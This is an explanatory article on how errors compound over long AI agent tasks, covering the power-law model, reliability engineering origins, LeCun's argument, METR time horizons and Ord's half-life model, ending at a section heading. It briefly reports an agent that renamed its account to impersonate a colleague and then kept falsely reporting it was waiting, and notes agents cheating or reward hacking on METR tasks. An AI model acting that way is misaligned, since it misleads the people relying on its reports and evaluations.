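# Models of how errors compound over long AI agent tasks

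## The claim that success equals step accuracy to the power of the number of steps

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, working in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Agents write software, search the web and do office work, and some of their tasks take hundreds of actions. Each action is another chance to make a mistake, so researchers want to know how the chance of finishing a task depends on its length. In the simplest model, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting a single step right raised to the power of the number of steps.

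*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. A run, or trajectory, is one attempt at the task, including everything the agent did and saw from its first action to its last. A step is the unit used to measure the task's length, here one action and its result. In the run the paper describes, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes and never copied the repository.

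Suppose an agent needs ten steps for a task and gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over 50 such steps, the chance falls to about 8%. In general, under the power model, an agent with accuracy p per step finishes a task of n steps with probability p^n.

### Its origin in reliability engineering

Engineers used the formula for series systems long before there were AI agents. A series system works only if every component works. Rausand derives the formula in *System Reliability Theory*. Let Xᵢ be 1 if component i works and 0 if it does not. The system works exactly when the product X₁X₂…Xₙ equals 1, so its reliability is the expected value of that product. If the components are independent, this equals the product of their expected values, p₁p₂…pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that component i works. If every component has the same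 reliability p, the system's reliability is p^n.

The result is called Lusser's product law, though sources disagree about its origin. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the mathematician Robert Lusser joined the German V-1 missile programme as a consultant after its first ten missiles had all failed despite careful work and high-quality parts, and he quickly derived the law. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, instead ties the discovery to tests of the V-2, and Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit both Lusser and the mathematician Erich Pieruschka. Kopp adds that the law replaced a "weak link" model, in which a system is as reliable as its least reliable part. For two parts in series, one 90% reliable and the other 80%, the weak link model gives a reliability of 80%, while the product law gives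 72%.

By 1952 this calculation was a standard warning. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, succeeds 60% of the time, and one with 300 succeeds only 5% of the time. He also calculated that, to keep the whole missile's failure rate to 5%, five large components may each fail 1% of the time, but 50 smaller ones may each fail only 0.1% of the time.

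Carhart's history of the V-2 shows how much such a backward calculation depends on the series assumption. The rocket had about 30,000 parts and, by the end of the war, a reliability of 75 to 80%. If every part had been essential and independent, 75% would imply that each failed about once in 100,000 flights. It is more likely that many parts could fail without bringing the rocket down, in which case the exponent should be smaller than 30,000.

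### LeCun's argument about text generators

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, brought the formula into the debate about language models in 2023. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. In posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun reasoned that if each token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He argued that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that a real solution would require models that are not autoregressive. On a slide for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the decay "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still describing autoregressive models as doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto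 regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), who dispute the argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, calculate that with an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. LeCun's slides count a token as three quarters of a word, so a 1,000-word answer has about 1,330 tokens, and at the same error rate its chance of being correct is below two in a million. Yet Arbuzov and colleagues point out that models write coherent outputs several pages long. Either the error rate is far below 1%, or most of what would ordinarily be called wrong tokens do not count towards it.

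The first objection was that many different texts are correct. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* observed that an output can take many paths to an acceptable answer. This has limited force against LeCun himself, because he pictures a tree with many good branches, and e counts only departures from all of them. The objection does apply to versions of the argument that assume one right answer, such as the formal statement in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). Anyone who estimates e by comparing a model's output with a single reference text will count harmless synonyms as errors and overestimate e.

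A model can also recover from a wrong token. In the same discussion, the writer Gwern argued that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong estimate, then revise it and finish with the right answer. The chance of error then rises and falls, whereas under (1 − e)^n it can only rise. Even *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun's slide cites, includes a proposition that allows some chance c of recovering from a mistake. With an error rate ε, its upper bound on success approaches c/(c + ε) as tasks get longer, which is above zero whenever recovery is possible.

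LeCun could fairly reply that a text containing an error and its correction never left the tree of correct answers. But almost any passage can still be followed by a correction, so under that definition a text would hardly ever leave the tree until it was about to end, and there would be no reason to expect the same e at every token. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun himself calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, rightly says that the algebra is valid and that the open question is whether real systems, especially those with a program checking their output, make the kind of errors it describes.

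### The exact product and the four assumptions

Part of the confusion goes away once one writes down the product that always holds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) does this with the chain rule of probability:

P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first step is right, and each later pₜ is the chance that step t is right given that all the steps before it were. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any agent, however strongly its errors depend on one another.

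The condition "given that all the steps before it were" matters a great deal, as an example from the survey shows. An agent takes two steps, and the same toss of a fair coin decides whether both succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their separate success rates gives a quarter. The true chance of success is a half, which the chain rule correctly gives as ½ × 1, because the second step is certain to succeed once the first has. When errors tend to occur together like this, multiplying the separate accuracies underestimates the agent's chance of success.

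To get from the identity to p^n as the probability of finishing a task, one has to make four assumptions:

1. Any failed step fails the task. The agent in the software company might misread an irrelevant message and still start the server, and then this assumption would be false.
2. Nothing repairs an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds this in by measuring the distance between the output and a reference text in such a way that further tokens can never reduce it.
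3. All steps are equally hard. Sending a chat message and configuring a server would need the same p. Arbuzov and colleagues drop this assumption and give a small set of decisive tokens an error rate of their own.
4. Errors are independent, so that the outcome of one step has no bearing on the outcome of another.

The formula does not strictly require steps to be independent. If every conditional accuracy pₜ equals the same p, then p^n follows, and what happens after the first error doesn't matter because the run has already failed. Independence matters for measurement because it lets a researcher estimate p from any steps, including steps tested in isolation and steps in runs that have already gone wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy in this way, counting a step as correct if the model updates its previous state correctly,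 whether or not that state was itself correct. Its task accuracy counts only runs without any mistakes. Under the power model, a researcher can compute task accuracy from step accuracy, but this doesn't work if errors make later errors more likely or if some tasks are harder than others.

Researchers still use the formula, often with one of its assumptions loosened. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models when splitting work among several agents is worthwhile. It treats each call to the language model as a step, and a task succeeds only if every step does. It assumes that steps fail independently, but lets the error rate vary with the amount of text the model has to read and with its thinking budget. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) keeps all four assumptions for what it presents as an ideal law, and adds the bound (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN), where e is the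 base of natural logarithms.

### How far a given accuracy reaches

The formula also works in reverse. Set p^H equal to a success rate s, take logarithms, and the result is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

which is the horizon, the number of steps at which success has fallen to s. Sinha and colleagues state it as a proposition, and they note that it rests on simplifying assumptions like LeCun's.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
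|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 4.4 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 22.2 | 69.0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 223 | 693 |

With a step accuracy of 0.99, a 68-step task succeeds slightly more than half the time, and a 69-step task just under half the time.

When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is approximately the error rate, ε = 1 − p, so the horizon at 50% is roughly 0.69/ε. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make the horizon much longer. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it removes nine errors in ten and extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693. Adding the same 0.9 points to an accuracy of 0.80 would extend it from 3.1 steps to 3.3.

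Pessimists and optimists both rely on this relation. The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defender of LeCun who argues that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would only double the length of text a model can keep coherent. Sinha and colleagues see the same doubling as a reason to keep investing. Accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71% to extend the horizon from one step to two, but only from 98.9% to 99.5% to extend it from 64 steps to 128. Progress on a test of short questions would therefore seem to be tapering off while the length of task an agent can manage kept doubling.

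The disagreement is therefore about how fast ε can fall, which the formula doesn't determine. The formula does reveal a gap in the pessimistic argument, because an ε that never reaches zero rules out only tasks of unlimited length. An error rate of about one in 100,000 is enough for a 90% chance of completing 10,000 steps. To conclude that long tasks are out of reach, one would have to show that the error rate stops falling well above the level those tasks require, and LeCun does not show this.

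### Hazard and survival curve

All of this assumes that p is constant over a run. Sinha and colleagues' own experiments found that it was not, and in most rival models it varies. To describe that variation, those models use two terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last.

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. In the notation of the chain rule it is hₜ = 1 − pₜ. The survival curve, S(n), is the probability of succeeding at a task of n steps, which one reads as the probability of not having failed by step n:

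S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Kopp similarly defines the reliability of hardware as the probability that a system survives over a given time. Task length can also be measured in minutes of a skilled person's work instead of steps, which makes the hazard a rate per minute. The word "survival" is partly figurative for agents, since researchers seldom track when a run goes wrong. They usually record success or failure on many separate tasks of different lengths and fit the survival curve to the results.

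In the power model, the hazard stays at 1 − p, so the same fraction of the remaining runs fails at each step. An agent with a constant hazard of 0.6% succeeds on about 55% of 100-step tasks. So does an agent with a hazard of 5% for the first ten steps and 0.1% after that, so testing only at that length would not distinguish them. On ten-step tasks, the agent with the constant hazard succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the other. On 200-step tasks, it succeeds only 30% of the time, while the other succeeds about half the time.

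## What counts as a step, and how task length is measured

A survival curve plots success against task length, so drawing one requires deciding what to count as a step. The run in the simulated software company could have anywhere from two to 201 steps. The log holds 201 events, and the agent took 98 actions. Wang and colleagues find only two changes to anything outside the agent, the renamed account and the message to the wrong colleague, and argue that these are what matter.

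### Candidate units

Tokens are the smallest unit. The token count tracks a run's cost and how much text the model has to handle, but it is a poor measure of how many chances there were to go wrong. Wang and colleagues mention Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business. Its runs exceed 20 million tokens, although the decisions are simple. If each token counts as a step, the power model would require an error rate of about one in 29 million for the agent to succeed half the time. That figure means little when most of the tokens could have been different without hurting the business.

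Actions, or tool calls, are closer to what people usually mean by a step, because the agent sees a result after each one and can react to it. But they vary in size. One agent may write a program in ten large calls, and another in thirty small edits. If the first gets 99% of its calls right and the second 99.5%, the second is less likely to finish (86% against 90%) despite its better step accuracy. Agents also take fewer actions than people on the same task, partly because they often write code in one go, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models.

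A turn is one exchange with the model, and it can contain many steps. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, a step consists of looking up the number that belongs to a word and adding it to a running total. The experimenters can ask for one step per turn or for many. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, so the length of that task is one if measured in turns and more than 2,100 if measured in steps.

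Subtasks, such as "find out where the repository is", stay the same however an agent goes about them. But someone has to decide where one subtask ends and the next begins, and two people may decide differently. This is easiest in puzzles, and MAKER, a puzzle-solving system, counts each move as a step.

External changes are what an agent does to files, accounts and people. They are worth counting separately because they are hard to undo. Restoring the agent's memory, for example, would not have changed the account's name back. But an agent may read fifty documents and answer a question without making any external changes, so this count can miss a lot of work. It also leaves out omissions, such as the long wait for a reply in the software company, which was a large part of what went wrong.

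### Converting between units

Under the power model, the choice of unit would hardly matter. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its actions right and each subtask takes five actions. It then completes 0.99^5, or about 95%, of its subtasks. A task of 100 actions is also a task of 20 subtasks, and the agent's chance of finishing it is 37% either way, because for any group size k

(p^k)^(n/k) = p^n

One study could therefore report a step accuracy of 99% and another 95%, and both could be describing the same agent.

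The conversion fails if errors are not independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands one subtask in a hundred, gets all five of its actions wrong, and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of its actions right, but it now also completes 99% of its subtasks. If the misunderstandings are independent, it finishes 82% of tasks with 20 subtasks, whereas compounding its per-action accuracy over the same 100 actions would predict 37%.

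It also fails if some steps are unnecessary. Suppose the errors are again independent, but each subtask still succeeds with one wrong action, such as a search that turns up nothing. An agent that gets 99% of its actions right then completes 99.9% of its subtasks and 98% of its tasks.

### Required and realised length

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run. In their example, a task that requires twenty operations takes eighty because of repeated failures.

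Plotting success against the number of actions an agent took is a mistake, because failing can change that number. Suppose an agent attempts the same twenty-operation task 100 times. In 70 runs it finishes after 20 actions. In the other 30 it gets stuck, repeats itself and stops after 80. The failures made those runs longer, but a plot would show 100% success at 20 actions and 0% at 80, which wrongly suggests that length caused the failures. An error rate calculated from these runs would also be wrong. Thirty failures in 3,800 actions is about 0.8% per action, which predicts 85% success over twenty operations, but the agent succeeded in only 70% of runs.

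The distortion can also go the other way, because some agents fail by giving up. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs of two OpenAI models by cause. Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating failed actions and 8 from abandoning the task too early. Of 32 failures by the later model o1, 2 came from repetition and 16 from giving up. On a plot of observed steps, GPT-4's failures would probably cluster among the long runs and many of o1's among the short ones, even if both models had attempted identical tasks. METR also stops its agents at a limit it sets on tokens and time, which partly determines how long a run lasts when an agent keeps repeating failed actions.

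### Minutes of human work

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not by the number of steps the agent takes. It measures an agent by its time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve (METR, 2026), so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

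METR obtains the human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asking them to work as quickly as possible. The original study by Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds, and the longest takes 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

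Some of the times are estimates. Kwa and colleagues had timed attempts for 148 of 169 tasks and relied on researchers' guesses for the other 21. Measured times are scarcer for long tasks, since timing people on them is expensive. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in the whole collection have an expert's estimate instead of measured times, and that the measured tasks typically had about four attempts each. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. It adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's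 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even the measured times depend on which attempts are counted and how they are averaged. In the two sets of longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR leaves out the failures because, it says, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Still, a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. METR estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%.

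Measured task length depends far more on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave issues from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

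Even an accurately measured hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of steps. A task may take an hour because it has sixty one-minute parts, which give sixty chances of error, or because a single part needs an hour's thought, which gives perhaps one. METR describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By that rule, the additions of Sinha and colleagues are also short, since several people could each add up part of the list. Both are long in the power model, because an agent that has to get all 1,000 problems right has 1,000 chances to fail, whether or not the work could be shared.

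Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the models, then compared these estimates with how long the tasks took humans. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between two and thirty minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

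Outside software, the link between human completion time and model failure can be too weak to use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Tasks that take humans the same time can also differ in difficulty for a model from one domain to another. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two hours for software tasks and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

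### The HORIZON benchmark

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes back to counting steps, but counts the steps a task requires. Its benchmark, HORIZON, gives each task an intrinsic horizon, H*, which is the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent needs to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, from the search to the checkout. If an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part of a simple task, that still counts as failing at a short task. H* can come from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task, or a formal specification.

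The benchmark then lengthens tasks level by level. For operating system and database tasks, each level inserts steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, typically one or two permission checks in the operating system and perhaps two or three filtering operations in the database. For web tasks and embodied agents, which control a simulated robot, each level adds another separate task. H* is the sum over the separate tasks plus any coordination they need, such as checking that the robot did not knock over a cylinder while stacking cubes.

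Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on over 700 tasks. Success generally held steady or fell slightly over the first levels, then dropped sharply. If accuracy per level is constant, the power model instead predicts that success will fall by the most percentage points at the first added level. But this is not yet evidence against a constant accuracy per action, because later levels may add more actions than earlier ones.

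The benchmark also shows why step counts do not transfer between kinds of agent. An embodied agent may move a single coloured cube reliably but fail completely once a task needs three movements in a row. Part of the reason is physical, since a gripper can drop a block at random even when the plan is right. Web agents remain robust at comparable step counts, though three actions would complete less than half of the headphones task. Yet when Wang, Bai and colleagues plotted success by level, web agents collapsed very early, while agents in the operating system and the database lasted longer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an extra level on the web is a whole additional task with many actions, while in the operating system it may be a single permission check.

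H* has a weakness too, because the smallest number of actions depends on which actions are available. An agent that can put three shell commands on one line needs fewer actions than one that must issue them separately, so H* is comparable only between agents with the same tools.

### What a usable definition needs

To test any model of compounding errors, a researcher needs a unit of work, or step, that meets three conditions. The number of steps must be fixed before the run, because otherwise failures change the length they are supposed to depend on. Someone must be able to check whether each step was done correctly, so that step accuracy can be measured. The number of steps must also be the same for every agent being compared. The additions used by Sinha and colleagues meet all three conditions, though the task is very artificial. The experimenters choose the list in advance, know the correct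 change in the total at every step, and can give each model the same work.

A similar approach is possible for more realistic work. For the software company task, one could list three conditions beforehand: Alex Turner has received the question, the repository is on the agent's machine, and the server is running. A short program could check each condition for any agent. The agent that renamed its account would have met none of them in 98 actions.

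Human minutes can also be set in advance and are the same for every agent, but nobody can check them one at a time.

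## The half-life model: a constant chance of failure per minute of human work

Researchers can't check an agent's work one human minute at a time, so they have to infer the hazard per minute. They give the agent many tasks of different lengths, record how often it succeeds, and look for a hazard that would produce those results. METR has collected data of this kind since 2025. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) argued that the data roughly fit a model in which each agent has its own fixed chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human.

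### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three sources. They wrote 66 themselves, each a single action that takes a software developer one to 30 seconds. Another 97 or so come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people at least a minute. These include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script to convert data between two formats after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). The other seven are machine learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours.

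Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. METR classes each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Kwa and colleagues group similar tasks into families and divide each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

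The last step is to fit a curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln T50 − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, and the fit chooses T50 and β. The formula is easier to read as odds:

P(success) / P(failure) = (T50 / t)^β

When t equals T50, the odds of success are even, so T50 is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls with task length. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one, which is T50 / 4^(1/β). Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve, because it is logistic in the logarithm of t.

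In the original study, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days. Horizons have since grown faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, which give a doubling time of about 129 days for models released since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). For models released since 2024, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days in January. In the data file, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a horizon of 17.4 hours.

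The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to about 61 hours. METR first reported 14.5 hours for the model, then revised the figure after correcting a mistake in the curve fitting. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and many of those have guessed completion times. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

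Cheating can make the result even less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR endorsed none of these estimates. All these figures predate METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

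### From a constant hazard to a half-life

Ord begins by asking what a time horizon means. If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task, which might just be two eight-hour tasks in a row?

Suppose the agent has the same small chance λ of failing in every minute of human work. Treating each minute as a step, the power model gives a success rate of (1 − λ)^t on a task of t minutes. There is nothing special about a minute, though, so cut each one into k equal pieces and give each piece a failure chance of λ/k. Success is then (1 − λ/k)^(kt), and as the pieces get smaller this approaches

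S(t) = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon is the length at which S(t) is one half, so λ = ln(2)/T50. Substituting this for λ gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T50 as the half-life, though an agent's half-life is measured in human work.

With a half-life of 12 hours, or 720 minutes, Opus 4.6 would have a hazard of just under one in a thousand per minute. It would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 71% of six-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

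In Ord's half-life model, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is 2^(−t/T50), where T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks of some length succeeds at 81% of tasks twice as long, and one that succeeds at 50% succeeds at 25%.

The exponential curve is also memoryless. If an agent has got through s minutes of work without failing, its chance of getting through another t minutes is

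S(s + t) / S(s) = S(t)

and s drops out. Eleven hours into a 12-hour task, Opus 4.6 would have a 94% chance of surviving the last hour, the same as it had for the first. No other continuous survival curve has this property, which Ord calls surprising for agents that reason. One might have expected the hazard to fall as an agent learns its way around a task, or to rise as its context fills up with old mistakes.

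As in the power model, dividing the work differently doesn't change the risk of failure. In Ord's example, a 60-minute task carries the same risk as a 20-minute task plus forty one-minute tasks. This assumes that a minute of routine work is as risky as a minute of hard thinking.

### Horizons at higher success rates

A half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. Let T_p be the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p. Setting 2^(−T_p/T50) equal to p and taking logarithms gives

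T_p / T50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Horizon as a fraction of T50 | Horizon if T50 is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 (about 1/7) | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/69) | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/693) | 1 minute |

Starting from 90% reliability, each extra nine cuts the horizon by a factor of about ten, because the allowed chance of failure is ten times smaller while the hazard stays the same. Any error in T50 changes these horizons by the same proportion. Opus 4.6's T50 interval of 5.3 to 61 hours, for example, gives a 99% horizon of about 5 to 53 minutes.

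METR does not publish 99% horizons, so the last two rows can't be checked against its measurements. Measuring 99% horizons would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred are impossible because of a faulty description or scoring program, even a flawless agent scores only 98%.

### The delay between thresholds

If progress in AI halves the hazard λ every D days, then the horizon T_p = −ln(p)/λ doubles every D days, whatever p is. Ord offers this as an explanation for why Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% horizon (207 days) as for the 80% horizon (204 days).

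The agreement is only weak evidence for a constant hazard. Any curve gives equal doubling times if progress stretches it towards longer tasks without changing its shape. METR's curve would do this if β were the same for every agent.

If the model is right, it can also be used to estimate how long users must wait for reliability. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and growing by a factor of 69 takes about 6.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they first reached 50%. Ord's rounded figures for the other thresholds are one year for 80%, two years for 90% and six years for 99.9%. At the more recent pace of 129 days per doubling, the waits would be seven months for 80%, just under a year for 90%, 2.2 years for 99% and 3.3 years for 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going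 from 99% to 99.9%, would then take about 14 months, compared with nearly two years at the older pace.

### Evidence for and against a constant hazard

Ord's main evidence is a visual comparison. He took Kwa and colleagues' plots of six agents' success rates and added an exponential curve to each, alongside METR's curve. Both curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis. The exponential seemed to fit better for some agents and worse for others. Ord judged the two about equally good overall and preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number per agent, while METR's curve has two. He did not report a statistical comparison of the fits, but he called for one.

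Ord also compared the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the version of the study he used. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The model predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Later figures confirm that this margin is wide. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR reported horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes for the same agent in March 2026, on the original version of its task collection. Those horizons give a ratio of about 0.36, which is above the prediction.

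Newer agents allow a broader check. The horizons below are METR's, as listed by Metavert, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted from the half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 | 3.9 hours |
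| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 | 5.6 hours |

All six ratios are well below 0.32. These agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than their half-lives imply, so their hazard per minute seems to be higher on short tasks than on long ones. Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

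All six agents deviate from the constant-hazard prediction in the same direction, but the evidence against a constant hazard is weaker than this agreement suggests. For four of the agents, the predicted 80% horizon lies inside METR's 95% interval for the measured one. The prediction for GPT-5.4 falls just outside the interval, and only the one for Opus 4.6 misses by a wide margin. The agents also attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would have lowered all six ratios together. Undetected cheating may have made the long tasks look easier than they were, since METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate. Both horizons also come from METR's fitted curve, so the ratio partly depends on the curve shape METR chose.

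The half-life model also has a problem with shorter tasks. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed at 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between those lengths are almost equally hard for AI models, so an agent's success rate should barely change. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where their single-action tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. The chance of failure per minute of human work evidently varies with the kind of task.

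Human success declines more slowly than the model predicts. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would succeed at 25% of three-hour tasks and about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failed subtasks. He also notes that the human curve pools people of different abilities, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and METR has said that many of the human failures had little to do with the task.

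### What Ord inferred about subtasks and recovery

Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence of why agents fail at long tasks. One would expect a constant hazard if a task consisted of many subtasks in sequence and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. He argues that a constant hazard would also suggest that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The inference about recovery is the weaker of the two, because an agent that repairs most of its errors can still have a constant hazard if the errors it fails to repair come at a steady rate. After reading transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues listed agents' growing ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons had lengthened. Agents could be recovering better and still have a constant hazard, since better recovery would lower the hazard without necessarily changing the shape of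 the curve.

Ord claims only that the hazard appears to be roughly constant on METR's tasks. He treats a constant hazard as the default assumption until the data justify a more complicated one, such as a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall. He also warns that the result may not carry over to other work. METR's tasks are all scored automatically, involve no other agents and put few limits on resources. AI systems fail at some tasks that people do in seconds and easily do others that would take people a very long time.

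His last caution is that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. If so, averaging over easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to fall with length, even if it were constant within every task.

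## Other curves fitted to the same data, and what they predict for high reliability

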